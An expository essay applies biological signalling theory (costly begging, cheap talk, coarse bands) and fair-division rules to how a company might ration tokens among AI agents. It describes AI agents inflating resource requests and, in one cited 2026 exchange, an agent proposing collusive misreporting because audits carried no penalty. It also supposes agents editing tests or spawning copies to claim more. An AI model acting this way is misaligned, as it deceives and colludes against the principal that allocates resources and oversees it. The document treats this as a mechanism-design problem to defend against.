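Penn and Számadó argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. Its acceptance rested largely on a model that Alan Grafen published in 1990, which they read as supporting a different idea. In that model, males differ in how much a stronger signal costs them, and each invests the amount that benefits it most given its condition, so the model doesn't reward waste. The mathematics seems to settle the main point, that a signal can be honest without being wasteful or even costly. The price formula is still one solution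 among many, and it may be the most practical one for a principal that cannot observe how much an agent needs.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment that supports the distinction. In it, 196 students played a game in which high-quality and low-quality senders chose between two signals to win a prize of 1,200 Hungarian forints from a receiver. The receiver won only by rewarding high-quality senders and refusing the others. The researchers separately varied what high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal and how much switching to it cost each type.

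| Condition | Honest signals |
|---|---|
| High-quality senders pay 100 forints for the stronger signal | 60% |
| They pay nothing | 57% |
| They receive 100 forints | 59% |
| Both signals cost the same | 49% |
| Switching to the stronger signal costs every sender 1,500 forints | 56% |
| Switching costs low-quality senders 1,500 and high-quality senders 200 | 71% |

Senders were more honest when lying was unprofitable and telling the truth was profitable, but the amount an honest sender paid made almost no difference. In the most honest condition, theory predicts that every signal will be truthful, yet receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time. The game was also about quality rather than need. Still, a principal who sets the incentives exactly right may have to wait for agents to learn them, or may never see full honesty.

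### What begging costs a chick

Godfray's model seemed to require begging to be costly, so biologists set out to measure the cost. Early measurements of chicks' oxygen use suggested that begging takes little energy, but even a small drain might slow a chick's rapid growth. In 2001 the biologist Rebecca Kilner reported that captive canary chicks grew less when they had to beg more. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* (Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues, 2014) reports that experiments by then had found slower growth in three species and no effect in three others.

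In most of these experiments, researchers give all the chicks the same amount of food but make some beg much longer for it. Most earlier ones had lasted less than a day, so Soler and colleagues ran theirs for five days, with 81 house sparrow chicks from 21 nests. One group begged for 360 seconds an hour and the other for less than 10. Within six hours, the chicks that begged longer showed a weaker immune response to a test injection. After 48 hours they also weighed less for their size. Over the whole experiment they gained less weight and appeared to use more energy.

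In *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025) suspected that handling had caused some of these effects. In experiments like the one with sparrows, researchers stimulated the hard-begging chicks more often than the others, and stress alone can weaken the immune system. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues therefore kept 58 spotless starling chicks in pairs, carried each pair to the same room and played both chicks the same recording of a parent's feeding call. They fed one chick as soon as it opened its mouth and kept the other begging for 30 seconds longer. Over two days, the hard-begging chicks begged for an average of 97 seconds an hour and the others for about 27. The researchers found that the extra begging had no significant effect on any of 14 measures of weight, a stress hormone, immune function and chemical damage to cells.

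The starling experiment had better controls but was a milder test, because the sparrows begged nearly four times as long per hour and for three more days. But the starlings' level was closer to what an exaggerating chick might plausibly do, since wild broods of the same age averaged about 59 seconds an hour. The sparrows' immune response was already weaker after six hours, so the length of the experiment can't fully explain the disagreement. The safest conclusion is that two days of moderate extra begging does a starling chick little harm. A small harm remains possible, as do harms the experiment did not measure, such as attracting predators.

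None of this shows whether exaggeration would benefit a chick, because a chick that begs harder in nature may also get more food. Moreno-Rueda and Redondo (2012), in *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs*, came closer to testing that. They divided 24 southern shrike chicks into three groups, made two of them beg hard and gave one of those two about 25% more food. The extra food did not make up for the harm to the chicks' immune systems. The theory calls for this comparison, but each group had only eight chicks.

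Begging may also reveal less in nature than it does in the models. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, found that a wild starling chick's posture and calls together reduced uncertainty about its time without food by less than 5%. If parents learn so little from begging, it may not need a high cost to stay as honest as it is. Someone designing a charge for AI agents can take a useful formula from the biology, but not a measured price.

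### When both sides would prefer silence

Even a cost that keeps every request honest may not be worth imposing. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared the Sir Philip Sidney game with one in which the agent never asks and the principal does what is best on average. The table shows this comparison for the numbers used above, with the cost of asking set at 0.25, the lowest that keeps requests honest. Each player's score includes half of the other's.

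| Share of agents with high need | Arrangement | Agent's average score | Principal's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Costly honest requests | 1.10 | 1.255 |
| 20% | No requests, principal never gives | 1.00 | 1.250 |
| 50% | Costly honest requests | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| 50% | No requests, principal always gives | 1.35 | 1.20 |

When high need is rare, both sides do better if agents can make costly requests, though the principal gains very little. When half of the agents have a high need, both sides would be better off if nobody could ask. The requests are all honest and the principal uses them correctly, but they cost more than the information is worth.

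The cost of asking has to be high enough to deter a low-need agent, however rare such agents are. A request's value comes from the decisions it changes. If nearly every agent has a high need, a principal that always gives will seldom be wrong, so the information from requests saves it little. Every high-need agent still has to bear the full cost of asking.

This problem also arises with ordinary numbers. Bergstrom and Lachmann examined a version in which each side's need is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. In that version, both sides do worse with costly requests than with guesswork whenever relatedness is below about 0.82. Parents and chicks, like full siblings, have a relatedness of only ½.

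The two sides can nevertheless get stuck with costly requests. Once the principal expects needy agents to ask, it takes silence as a sign of low need. An agent that stops asking loses the resource, and it has no way to tell the principal that it no longer asks even when its need is high.

### Charging an AI agent without waste

In these models, asking uses up resources. The energy that a chick spends on begging is lost to the whole family, and the parent is worse off too because it has a stake in the chick. A charge on an AI agent's requests doesn't have to cause this kind of loss.

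Suppose the charge is deducted from the score used to train the agent. The deduction affects what the agent learns to request but takes nothing from the repair or the company's other jobs. With half of the agents in high need, the principal's average score in the example rises from 1.19 to 1.25, above the 1.20 it would get without requests. Bergstrom and Lachmann's objection therefore no longer applies to the principal here.

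A charge can also be a transfer, in which the agent gives up something the principal can use elsewhere. An agent that cares about the principal's other jobs minds this kind of charge less, so the charge has to be higher. In the example, it doubles from 0.25 to 0.50, and the principal's average score rises to about 1.38.

The same adjustment simplifies the price per unit when the agent and the principal define success in the same way. The right price is then *G* however much the agent cares about other jobs, unless it cares about them fully and needs no price. The agent's concern for those jobs makes it count a fraction of the loss when it takes a unit, but it counts the same fraction of the payment as a gain, and the two cancel out. The principal no longer has to estimate ψ, which is probably the hardest of the quantities to measure.

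With a transfer, the agent's side still scores 1.10 on average, compared with 1.35 if the principal always gave. That may not matter if the company trained the agent itself, but an outside supplier that bears the charge can raise its other prices or refuse the job.

This all assumes that the agent responds to the charge, and it isn't obvious what would count as a cost to an AI agent. Requesting 40,000 takes it no more effort than requesting 20,000. A principal could impose several kinds of charge, which differ in what they waste and in when they would have any effect.

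The most direct method is a *score deduction* for larger requests during training. This should favour agents that ask for less, as long as the deduction is not so high that they learn to leave repairs unfinished. Once training ends, so does the deduction, and the principal relies on the agent to keep the habit in situations that may look quite different. Telling a trained agent in its instructions that large requests will count against it is a weaker measure, because it works only if the agent already tends to act on such statements.

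A *smaller later budget* is a transfer, since other jobs can use the tokens the agent gives up. It deters an agent from asking for too much only if the agent takes later tasks into account. An agent that starts afresh on each job, and was rewarded separately for each job in training, has no reason to protect its later budget.

Deducting the charge from the grant itself would do very little to keep requests honest. If our coding agent needs 20,000 tokens, asks for 40,000 and loses a tenth of the grant to the charge, it still has 36,000, so it has lost only tokens it did not need. An agent that does need 40,000 can allow for the charge by asking for about 44,400.

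*Delay* is closer to the chick's cost. If larger requests wait longer, a repair that needs a lot of tokens arrives late, which hurts the company as well as the agent. Delay can also be a weak deterrent. Users of the IBM supercomputers described earlier could often have started sooner by giving tighter estimates, but mostly did not.

Requiring a long written justification has a similar drawback. The effort might deter a person, but a language model can easily produce pages of argument. The company usually pays for the tokens, so most of the cost falls on the company rather than the agent. The text may still be useful if it contains something the principal can check.

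## What a free request can reveal

Many companies won't charge their agents for asking, and some charges would have little effect anyway. A free request can still reveal something about how much an agent needs, but usually only within a broad range.

### From exact figures to bands

Suppose a company's jobs need anything from 0 to 120,000 tokens, with every amount equally likely. The company wants to grant exactly what each job needs, but each agent wants 5,000 tokens more. If the company grants every request in full, agents ask for 5,000 more than they need. When the company notices and subtracts 5,000 from each request, agents start adding 10,000. The company then subtracts 10,000, and so on, so it can't reliably infer a job's exact need from the agent's request.

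The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what can hold instead. In equilibrium, the informed side in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With the numbers above, and with each side's loss growing as the square of the distance from the grant it wants, the company can distinguish at most three bands:

| Agent's need | Company's grant |
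|---|---|
| 0–20,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000–60,000 | 40,000 |
| 60,000–120,000 | 90,000 |

The company grants the middle of each band because that is its best guess of what the agent needs. An agent that needs exactly 20,000 tokens wants 25,000. It has no preference between a low request, which would get it 10,000, and a middle request, which would get it 40,000, because both are 15,000 away from what it wants. Any agent that needs less does better with the low request. For example, one that needs 12,000 wants 17,000, which is much closer to 10,000 than to 40,000. The agent reports its band honestly because even the smallest exaggeration available would get it far more than it wants.

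The bands have to widen as need rises. An agent on the boundary between two bands wants an amount slightly above the boundary, and that amount must lie halfway between the two grants. If *b* is the extra amount the agent wants, each band must therefore be 4*b* wider than the one below it. This limits how many bands fit into the range:

| Extra tokens the agent wants | Most bands possible | Widths of the bands | Average gap between grant and need |
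|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 1,000 to 29,000, in steps of 4,000 | 5,200 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 8,000 to 40,000, in steps of 8,000 | 7,300 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 | 11,700 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 40,000 and 80,000 | 16,700 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 20,000 and 100,000 | 21,700 |
| 30,000 or more | 1 | 120,000 | 30,000 |

Even if the agent wants only 1,000 tokens more than it needs, less than 1% of the range, its requests can distinguish only eight bands, and the top one is 29,000 tokens wide. Large requests are therefore the least informative, though they are the ones a company most wants to understand. Once the agent wants 30,000 tokens more than it needs, its free requests reveal nothing. An agent that puts no weight on the company's other jobs and always has a use for more tokens is well past that point.

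Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most bands, before the agent learns its need. But the two sides may not reach that equilibrium. If the company ignores requests, agents have no reason to make them informative, and if requests are uninformative, the company is right to ignore them.

### Many possible groupings

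Biologists' models of need also allow many equilibria. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, studied the Sir Philip Sidney game with more than two levels of need. They proved that for any grouping of agents that keeps neighbouring levels of need together, some set of signal costs will make the grouping stable. But the most and least needy can't share a request while those in between make a different one.

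Their example has three equally common levels of need. Without the resource, the agent scores 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and with it the agent scores 1. The principal is pressed half of the time, when giving up the resource costs it 0.3, and relaxed the other half, when giving costs it 0.1. If each side gives the other's score a weight of ½, the lowest costs that keep each grouping stable are:

| Grouping | Who gets the resource | Lowest cost of asking |
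|---|---|---|
| All three levels together | Everyone, when the principal is relaxed | 0 |
| High and medium together, low apart | High and medium, when the principal is relaxed | 0.025 |
| High apart, medium and low together | High always, the others when the principal is relaxed | 0.125 |
| All three apart | High always, medium when the principal is relaxed, low never | 0.025 for medium, 0.15 for high |

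More precise requests cost more here, sometimes for little benefit. Suppose every agent has high or medium need, and then one low-need agent arrives. To keep all three levels distinct, every other agent would have to pay another 0.025 per request, however rare low-need agents are. If the low-need agent makes the same request as the medium-need agents instead, nobody else pays more, and the principal only occasionally gives the resource to an agent that hardly needs it.

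### A free request compared with a costly one

In a 1998 companion paper, "Talk is cheap", Bergstrom and Lachmann argued that a free but coarse request can leave both sides better off than an exact but costly one. This is clear in the version of the game where each side's score without the resource is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each side again gives the other's score a weight of ½, and the averages in the table include that share.

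| Arrangement | Agent's average score | Principal's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact requests, with the cost that keeps them honest | 1.083 | 1.260 |
| No requests | 1.109 | 1.281 |
| One free request, made by all but the least needy 7% | 1.117 | 1.283 |

The free request is best for both sides. It is stable because an agent that scores 0.93 on its own would gain only 0.07 from the resource. A principal that gives up the resource because of the request loses 0.14 on average, and the agent counts half of that loss, which is also 0.07. An agent at 0.93 therefore gains nothing overall by asking, so needier agents ask and less needy ones don't. Lachmann and Bergstrom found that when they split agents into just two groups, the split that works with free requests also brings the largest gain.

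The gain over having no requests is tiny, though, because 93% of agents make the same request. Free requests reveal more when each side gives more weight to the other's score. At a weight of 0.8, about 24% of agents stay silent, compared with fewer than 2% at 0.25. In this game, the main advantage of the free request is that it avoids the cost of the exact one.

### When free requests stop working

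If asking is free in the two-level game, the conditions for honesty given earlier can all hold only if the resource is worth more than 1/*r*² times as much to the high-need agent as to the low-need one, where *r* is the weight each side gives the other. With a weight of ½ the ratio must exceed 4, and with a weight of ¼ it must exceed 16.

Brilot and Johnstone (2003), in *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. They found that free signalling is likely to be stable only if need varies so much that the least needy gain much less from extra resources than the most needy. They expect this to be more common early in a chick's growth, when parents can more easily fill the whole brood and a fed chick gains little from more food. An AI agent is in a similar position when it has finished its repair and extra tokens would add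 nothing. But if every agent can always use more tokens, for example to keep searching for a better answer, even the least needy gain a lot by asking.

A free request can be much more precise if the principal can check it. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, compare the peacock's train with the black bib of a male sparrow, which indicates how well the bird fights. The bib takes little effort to produce, but other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs are misleading. Honest signals can then be almost free because only false ones are punished. However, a receiver who misreads an honest signal may punish the sender. Similarly, a company that punishes agents for high requests may punish an agent whose honest estimate turns out to be wrong.

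Repeated dealings can also help. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which signals that take little to send evolve despite a conflict of interest, as long as the same individuals meet repeatedly. Repetition would do little for an agent that starts every job afresh.

### Getting to an honest arrangement

Agents may never reach an honest equilibrium, and they may not stay there if they do. In 1998, Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton simulated the evolution of begging and feeding in Godfray's model and found that populations that began at its honest equilibrium soon left it. They also found a range of equilibria between full signalling and none, in which only chicks below a certain condition beg. Across these equilibria, fitness rose as fewer chicks begged.

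In the simpler two-level game, honest costly signalling is stable once a population has it, but most populations may never reach it, according to Huttegger and Zollman's *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*. In their simulations, strategies become more common when they do better than the population average. When interests conflicted, populations starting from random mixtures were more likely to end up pooling than signalling honestly, and in some cases fewer than 20% reached honest signalling. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) reports similar simulations of 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the game. In almost half, honest costly signalling evolved from only a very small share of starting points.

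Signalling can also fail when both sides want exactly the same thing. Huttegger and Zollman describe such games with three equally likely situations to report, in which about 5% of starting populations settled on a code that didn't distinguish all three.

Computer programs that learn from rewards may also settle on something other than honest requests. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, such programs played the Sir Philip Sidney game. For some range of payoffs, most learned an arrangement in which the principal gives the resource without needing a signal, though fewer did so near the edge of that range. Those programs were far simpler than a language model, so the result is only suggestive for AI agents.

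A company can write down what each band means and train its agents to use the bands that way, whereas in evolution, a code has to emerge from random behaviour. But the simulations suggest that agents may later drift away from the agreed meanings if further training rewards them for getting more tokens.

### When some low-need agents also ask

A population can also settle into a *hybrid equilibrium*, between honesty and pooling, in which high-need agents always ask, low-need agents sometimes ask, and the principal grants only some requests. Huttegger and Zollman describe this as a possible outcome when asking itself has some downside, but not enough to keep every low-need agent silent.

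Take 100 agents, 20 with a high need and 80 with a low need, and the same payoffs as in the costly example earlier. There, a successful false request was worth 0.25 to a low-need agent, so asking had to cost at least that much to keep requests honest. If it costs only 0.1, the hybrid equilibrium works like this:

- All 20 high-need agents ask, and so do 30 of the 80 low-need agents.
- The principal grants 20 of the 50 requests at random, so on average 8 go to high-need agents and 12 to low-need ones.
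- A low-need agent expects to gain exactly what asking costs it (40% of 0.25 is 0.1), so it does equally well by asking or staying silent.
- Because 40% of requests come from high-need agents, the principal does equally well by granting or refusing.

When an agent makes a request here, the probability that it has a high need rises from 20% to 40%. But the principal gains nothing from this information, because it would do just as well by refusing everyone. If asking uses up resources, the principal is slightly worse off than if nobody could ask, since it bears part of that loss. If asking is free, this equilibrium disappears, because a low-need agent would always ask if there were any chance of success.

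A principal in this position would see in its records that agents who ask need more on average than agents who don't ask, and could easily mistakenly conclude that the requests are helping it allocate resources.

### What hungry starlings reveal

Most studies of begging check whether hungrier chicks beg more. Hungrier chicks usually do, but they would also beg more if begging were a coarse or partly dishonest signal of hunger. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido therefore measured how much a parent could learn about a spotless starling chick's hunger from how it begs.

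The researchers filmed 24 wild broods of six-day-old chicks in nest boxes in central Spain during the early-morning peak of feeding, and scored 934 feedings. For each feeding, they recorded how long every chick had gone without food, the order in which the chicks began begging, and how far each one stretched, on a scale from 0 (not begging) to 4 (fully upright). Chicks that had waited longer tended to stretch further and beg sooner. But a chick's posture reduced uncertainty about how long it had waited by only about 2.5%, and posture and begging order together reduced it by 3.3–4.1%. The paper's summary attributes the figure of under 5% to posture and calling, but the field result is for posture and begging order, because the researchers recorded calls only in the laboratory.

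Waiting times overlapped heavily between postures. Even the weakest begging posture and the strongest had 64% of their distributions in common.

For the laboratory experiment, the researchers took two five-day-old chicks from each of 25 nests. The next day they played the chicks a recording of a parent's feeding call 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. A chick usually began with its highest posture of the display and then relaxed through the lower ones, so the lower postures were mostly stages of relaxing rather than signs of moderate hunger. A full stretch appeared in 19% of displays after 30 minutes, 36% after 60 and 48% after 90.

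Given those percentages, a parent could infer little. Suppose a chick is equally likely to have waited 30, 60 or 90 minutes, a 33% chance each. If it stretches fully, the chance that it has waited 90 minutes rises to 47%, the chance of 30 minutes falls to 18%, and the chance of 60 minutes barely changes, at 35%. Only the extremes become easier to tell apart, which matches what Redondo and Parejo-Pulido found across their measures in both settings.

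Calls added little, since only three of the 11 features tested changed reliably with hunger. Some measures of timing, such as how long a chick held a posture, seemed by one calculation to remove between 42% and nearly all of the uncertainty, but hunger explained at most 6.4% of the variation in most of these measures. The calculation sorted fewer than 300 displays into as many as 100 narrow groups, which can make chance patterns look like information, so the very high figures probably shouldn't be taken at face value.

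A computer program used to infer hunger from the displays got most of its accuracy from the first two cues, how quickly the chick called and how far it stretched. Adding the display's total length improved accuracy further. But wild parents usually handed over the food within about four seconds of arriving, while displays in the laboratory lasted 13 seconds on average, so a display's length would often be known too late to affect which chick gets fed.

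Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that begging in this species fits a pooling equilibrium, or a display that mainly attracts attention, better than a finely graded signal. The better evidence for this is that grouping the four postures into two or three levels generally preserved as much information as keeping them separate, and often more. Low information alone wouldn't be enough, because a very noisy graded signal would also be hard to read. Still, the study covers one species at one age, and time without food measures only part of a chick's need.

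Parents may not need more detail. They brought a single feeding on about 94% of visits, so they only had to choose a chick, not measure its hunger. They favoured chicks that begged first, heavier chicks and those in good positions in the nest. A company choosing which of four waiting jobs gets the next block of tokens has a similar problem and may also need only a rough ranking.

### Three bands or an exact figure

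Suppose the company is choosing between two request forms. The first takes an exact figure, and the company grants it in full. The second offers a choice of 10,000, 40,000 or 90,000 tokens, and each agent chooses the amount closest to what it wants. The company sticks to its rule in both cases. The table shows how far the average grant is from what the job needs.

| Jobs' needs | Extra tokens the agent wants | Exact figure | Three bands |
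|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 120,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 11,700 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 120,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 120,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 17,700 |
| Within 3,000 of 10,000, 40,000 or 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 |

When needs are spread evenly and the disagreement is small, asking for an exact figure works better than rounding every job to one of three sizes. Each agent exaggerates by only 5,000 tokens, and the company loses less from that than it would from rounding. But if the company discounts the requests, the figures will start to climb, as they did in the first example.

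The bands do better once agents want more than 15,000 extra tokens. If large gaps do disproportionate harm, so that the company measures harm by the square of each gap, that threshold rises to about 23,500. Part of the bands' advantage comes from their cap of 90,000 tokens on any grant. When agents want 20,000 extra, an exact-figure form with a ceiling of 100,000 would have an average gap of 16,700, slightly smaller than the bands' average.

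Bands are most useful when jobs fall into distinct sizes. In the last row, an agent with a small job wants at most 23,000 tokens, which is closer to 10,000 than to 40,000, so it chooses the right band. The company misses only the small differences within each group. It could check past records to see whether jobs cluster like this.

The company can't set the boundaries wherever it likes. Suppose the form lists three equal bands, 0–40,000, 40,000–80,000 and 80,000–120,000, and the company grants the midpoint of whichever band an agent chooses. An agent that wants 5,000 tokens more than it needs will switch from the first band to the second once its need passes 35,000. If the company then lowers each grant to the average need of the agents choosing that band, the switch happens at about 31,000. With further adjustments it keeps falling, until the boundaries agents actually use are 20,000 and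 60,000, even though the form still shows 40,000 and 80,000.

In these comparisons, a token too few counts as no worse than a token too many. If running short ruins a job, the company should set each grant near the top of its band, which leaves more tokens unused when the band is wide.

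## Several agents drawing on one budget

So far, we have considered one agent and one principal, and counted other jobs only as alternative uses for the tokens. When several agents share a budget, what each one gets also depends on what the others ask for. An agent that expects the others to exaggerate may have to exaggerate too to keep its share.

### Two accounts of a begging brood

Biologists disagree about whether parents or chicks control how food is divided in a nest. In Godfray's account, the parents judge each chick's hunger from its begging and choose which to feed. In the account Mark Macnair and Geoffrey Parker developed in the late 1970s, the chicks scramble for the food and the one that begs hardest gets the most.

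These are hard to tell apart. Suppose two chicks divide a meal in proportion to how hard they beg. The whole meal is worth 2 to the hungrier chick and 1 to the other, each unit of begging reduces a chick's payoff by 1, and we ignore relatedness. If each chick begs the amount that is best for it given the other's begging, the hungrier one begs 0.44 and gets two-thirds of the meal, and the other begs 0.22 and gets a third. The hungrier chick begs more and eats more, just as it would if the parents were responding to honest signals.

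Strength also affects how food is shared in a scramble. If the less hungry chick is bigger and finds begging half as taxing, the two get equal shares. Parker, Royle and Hartley (2002), in *Begging scrambles with unequal chicks*, also found that shares depend on both need and competitive ability. Many of their predictions for scrambles resembled those for honest signalling, so they expected that observing how chicks respond to being fed would rarely distinguish the two.

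A better test is to look for feeding that changes when begging does not. *Resource allocation is determined by both parents and offspring* reports a burying beetle experiment in which one group of parents gave their larvae more food than control parents gave larvae of the same age, although the larvae begged about equally. In another group, parents provided less food over time while begging stayed the same. A pure scramble would produce neither result, though the paper concludes that the young also influence who gets fed.

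A company should be able to tell from its own allocation software which account applies. If agents draw on a common pool until it is empty, they are in a scramble. If a supervisor model reads their requests and decides what to grant, the arrangement resembles Godfray's account, but it becomes a scramble again if the supervisor favours the most insistent request. The company could test for this by rewriting the same requests in a uniform tone and checking whether the grants change.

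### How a rival can lower the cost of honesty

Competition might seem certain to make honesty more expensive. In 1999 the biologist Rufus Johnstone showed that it can do the opposite.

A version of the Sir Philip Sidney game with two agents shows how. The agents compete for the single resource, and if both ask, the principal picks one at random. The payoffs are the same as before, and half of all agents are in high need. Each player gives half weight to the scores of the other two.

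| | One agent | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of asking that keeps requests honest | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Principal's gain from costly requests, compared with no requests | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Each agent's gain from costly requests, compared with no requests | −0.25 | −0.03 |

A low-need agent now gains less by asking. Half of the time its rival has high need and also asks, and the low-need agent wins only half of those contests. When it wins one, it gains 0.4 but counts half of its rival's 0.9 loss, or 0.45, so winning leaves it worse off than losing. The requests are also more useful to the principal, which can use them to decide which agent to choose as well as whether to give.

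Most of this saving depends on the rivals caring about each other. If they cared about the principal but not each other, the lowest workable cost would be 0.225, barely below the original 0.25. Two coding agents rewarded in training only for their own repairs would probably be closer to that case.

Rivalry may also make honest signalling more stable. Godfray's equilibrium was unstable in the simulations described earlier, but Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues (2001), in *Role of begging and sibling competition*, report that adding direct competition between siblings stabilises it.

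### Do chicks with more rivals beg less honestly?

*Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds* (Caro, West and Griffin, 2016) compared about 60 species and measured honesty as the correlation between begging and need. Begging was less honest in species where chicks had nestmates, where parents were likely to breed again, and where parents often died or changed partners. The analysis drew on 108 studies, according to Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016). Long-lived seabirds such as albatrosses were among the most honest, while blackbirds and great tits, which raise larger broods and often change partners, were among the least.

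In *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, Bebbington and Kingma (2017) accepted that chicks with nestmates beg less honestly but disputed the role of relatedness. Caro and colleagues had reasoned that when parents separate, a chick's future siblings are only half-siblings, so the chick has less reason to leave food for them. Bebbington and Kingma replied that separated parents produce two sets of half-siblings, which together are worth as much to the chick as one set of full siblings. They reanalysed 63 species using parental death alone and found no link between it and honesty.

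*Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* (Levin, Caro and colleagues, 2019) answered that this counts siblings the chick did nothing to help. If a chick's restraint leaves each parent with enough extra food to raise one more chick, parents who stay together raise two more full siblings, worth 2 × ½ = 1 to the chick, while parents who separate raise two half-siblings, worth 2 × ¼ = ½. In the paper's model, the share of the parents' resources that a chick should take rises from two-thirds when parents never separate to eight-ninths when they always do.

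Levin and colleagues seem to be right about the theory, but the data are less convincing. A parent's death also makes future siblings less related, so the effect should have appeared in the reanalysis. Levin and colleagues point out that death and separation did not have significantly different effects in the original data. They also tested 15 species while allowing for the benefits parents gain by changing partners, but the result only just reached statistical significance. The undisputed finding about nestmates is more useful for a company running several agents. It suggests treating requests with more suspicion as more agents compete for a budget.

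### When the strongest get fed first

A weak correlation between begging and need doesn't necessarily mean that chicks are exaggerating their hunger. In some species, the parents aren't looking for the hungriest chick.

When food is plentiful, parents can raise the whole brood, and an extra worm usually does the most good for the chick in the worst condition, but that chick may die even if they feed it when food is scarce. In poor conditions, parents tend to respond less to begging and more to body size. A hoopoe mother sometimes pushes food into the beak of a large, silent chick while smaller ones beg.

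The same reversal can happen with tokens. Suppose one repair needs another 20,000 tokens, a second needs 70,000, and the two are equally valuable. With 90,000 tokens, the company funds both, and most of the budget goes to the larger repair. With 70,000, it can finish only one, and choosing the smaller repair leaves 50,000 tokens for other work.

Scarcity therefore changes which false reports help an agent get tokens. Suppose two agents each need 40,000 tokens, and the company has enough for only one. The first has a 30% chance of success and the second has a 60% chance, so the company should choose the second. But the first can get the tokens by claiming a 70% chance, or by claiming to need far less than 40,000. A company watching for inflated requests could miss both false claims.

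Parent birds partly avoid this problem by judging chicks on size, which a chick can't quickly fake. A company could similarly rank repairs by how many tests they already pass, as long as the agents can't edit the tests.

### Dividing tokens in proportion to requests

When requests exceed the budget, an obvious response is to cut them all by the same percentage. Suppose three agents need 180,000 tokens between them and the company has 90,000.

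| Agent | Need | Grant if all three are honest | Grant if this agent alone doubles its request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 15,000 | 25,700 |
| B | 60,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| C | 90,000 | 45,000 | 60,000 |

Each agent gains by doubling its request, and it needs every extra token it gets. If all three double, they get the same grants as when all three were honest, but an agent that went back to requesting its true need would get less. Each also has a reason to double again. If requests are capped, all three end up asking for the maximum and receive 30,000 tokens each, whatever their needs.

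Language models can work out that misstating their needs may get them more of a shared budget. In an exchange from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), two agents divided tokens in proportion to the value each stated. Their true values were 1 and 80, so honest statements would have given the first agent about 1% of the tokens. It proposed that both state 10, which would have given it half, and noted that the audit penalty was zero. The other agent had already refused to state a value of 1 because that would be dishonest. A single exchange can't show how common such offers are.

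Communication between rivals can also help. *Avian hissing sounds* describes barn owl chicks that call to one another while their parents are away. The hungriest chick calls more and for longer, and its siblings hold back for a while when a parent arrives. Owl chicks are relatives competing for prey they can't divide, so they lose less by holding back than unrelated agents would.

### A rule that removes the gain from inflating

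*Max-min fairness* starts from equal shares. Any agent that asks for less than its share gets what it asked for, and the rest is divided equally among the others. If the company has 120,000 tokens for three agents, each equal share is 40,000. Agent A takes the 30,000 it needs, and B and C split the other 90,000, or 45,000 each.

B and C would still get 45,000 tokens each if they asked for a million. A could get 40,000 by asking for more, but it has no use for the extra 10,000 because its need is limited. An agent that can always use more tokens will claim its full equal share, but it can't push the others below theirs.

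Most jobs use several resources, and a rule that handles each one separately can waste some of them. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. An agent's *dominant resource* is the one for which its task uses the largest fraction of the total supply, and the rule equalises the agents' shares of their dominant resources.

In the paper's example, a system has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. The first agent's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so its dominant resource is memory. The second agent's tasks each need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so its dominant resource is processors. The rule gives the first agent enough for three tasks (3 processors and 12 gigabytes) and the second enough for two (6 processors and 2 gigabytes). Each agent gets two-thirds of the system's total of its dominant resource, and all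 the processors are in use.

Now suppose the second agent lies about what each task needs:

| Second agent's claim per task | What it receives | Tasks it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 processors, 1 gigabyte (true) | 6 processors, 2 gigabytes | 2 |
| 3 processors, 2 gigabytes | 6 processors, 4 gigabytes | 2 |
| 4 processors, 1 gigabyte | 6 processors, 1.5 gigabytes | 1.5 |
| 3 processors, 12 gigabytes | 2.25 processors, 9 gigabytes | 0.75 |

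An agent that asks for more of one resource either gets a surplus it can't use or has the request counted against its share of the resource it does need. Other sensible rules lack this protection. If the agents received equal endowments and traded them in a competitive market, the second agent could raise its output from 1.64 tasks to 1.8 by claiming 2 gigabytes.

Ghodsi and colleagues also describe how people have gamed weaker rules. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time, so users ran programs that did nothing but occupy the processor.

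Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) showed in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that with *m* resources, dominant resource fairness can achieve as little as roughly 1/*m* of the best possible total value, and that every rule under which agents never gain by lying has the same weakness. They also assumed at first that part of a task is worth a proportional part of its value. If only whole tasks count, as with a repair that is useless until it works, no rule can prevent agents from gaining by lying, waste nothing and guarantee every agent at least the value of an equal split. Sadok, Campista and Costa add that the fairness guarantee holds only while demands stay constant. An agent that can launch copies of itself poses another problem, because each copy could claim its own share.

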